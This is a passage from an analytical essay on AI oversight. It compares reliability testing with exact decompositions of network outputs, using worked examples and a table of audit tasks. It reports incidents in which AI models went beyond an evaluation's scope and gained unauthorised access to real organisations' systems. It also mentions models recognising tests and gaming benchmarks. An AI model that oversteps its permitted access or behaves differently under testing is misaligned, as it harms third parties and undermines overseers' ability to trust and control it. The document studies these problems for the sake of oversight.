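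METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different risk, that AI might speed up AI research. For this review, METR had much more access, including to extensive private data. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Neither verdict depended on a complete account of any single output.

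### Are reliable tests more useful than explanations?

Some philosophers think overseers should worry less about explanations and more about testing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work, and prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism. Evidence that it worked justified prescribing it. London argues that we should likewise judge medical AI by careful checks of its accuracy and reliability.

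This is persuasive for common failures. If a network passes 3,000 tests drawn at random from the cases it will face, we can be about 95 per cent confident, without explaining the network, that it fails in fewer than one case in 1,000. Tests can also reveal behaviour nobody had thought to explain. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

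By the same arithmetic, random tests can miss rare failures. If the model had done this in only one run in 1,000, there would have been about a 4 per cent chance of seeing it in 43 runs. A network that answers ten million requests a day could pass all 3,000 random tests and still fail thousands of times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. These assumptions fail if the model recognises tests or if someone searches for prompts that break it.

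Kästner and Crook add that nobody can test every possible input, and that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed CLIP's tendency to rely on written labels. They cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires people who oversee high-risk systems to understand the systems' capacities and limitations well enough to detect anomalies and intervene. They think this requires knowing how a network's parts work together.

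There may not yet be a reliable test for the most serious risks. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on those benchmarks. London's argument depends on tests with a known relation to what happens in practice, as in a good clinical trial. Overseers can often do without explanations when they have such tests, but when they don't, explanations are most valuable as a source of ideas about what to test.

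### Where an exact record is enough

If we judge a decomposition by its purpose, as Williams and colleagues do, an exact local one suits a few tasks very well.

| Task | Is an exact local decomposition enough? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking how a score follows from the inputs | Yes | Nothing, if the weights and inputs are the right ones |
| Tracing one incident | For a single step at most | The transcript, and facts about the surroundings |
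| Testing a simplified account of one output | It can refute the account but not confirm it | Experiments that change the input or the network |
| Telling an applicant what to change | No | Runs on changed inputs |
| Finding a hidden aim | No | Varied prompts, and the training data if available |
| Approving a release | No | Tests, monitoring, and evidence about tendencies |

The applicant with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 20,000 should get a score of −1. Suppose the bank's records instead show −1.9, with contributions of +3.6 from income and −5.5 from debt. An auditor can see that a debt of 22,000 would contribute −5.5 and would also lower the multiplier to 0.09, giving +3.6 for income. The bank probably used an old figure for the debt. The auditor can use the list of contributions to locate the error without knowing how the network treats other applicants.

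Tracing an incident is more complicated because agents take many steps, and investigators first have to find the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

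A transcript is also an exact record of what a model read and wrote, and people can read it. Decomposing the whole transcript would be impractical. In Llama 3.2 3B, the matrices for one prediction from a 1,000-token prompt would contain about 9.4 billion entries, roughly three times the number of weights in the model. A decomposition makes more sense once a reader has found the step in the transcript where an agent went wrong. It could then show how much the output drew on a particular instruction, taking the attention weights as given.

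Part of the cause may also lie outside the network. In all four incidents, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A decomposition could trace an action to the word "simulation" in the prompt, but it could not show that the statement was false.

Finally, an auditor can use an exact decomposition to check a looser account. Suppose a program summarises why a model chose one word over a close rival by listing the twenty largest contributions from words in the prompt to each candidate's score. In the summary, the chosen word leads by 5.1 to 4.7. The full sums are 4.95 and 4.90, so the omitted terms removed most of the lead, and the summary makes the choice look less close than it was. The auditor can establish this without running the model again. If the full sums had matched the summary,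 she would know only that it had left out little on this prompt. She would still have to change the prompt to find out whether the listed words caused the choice.
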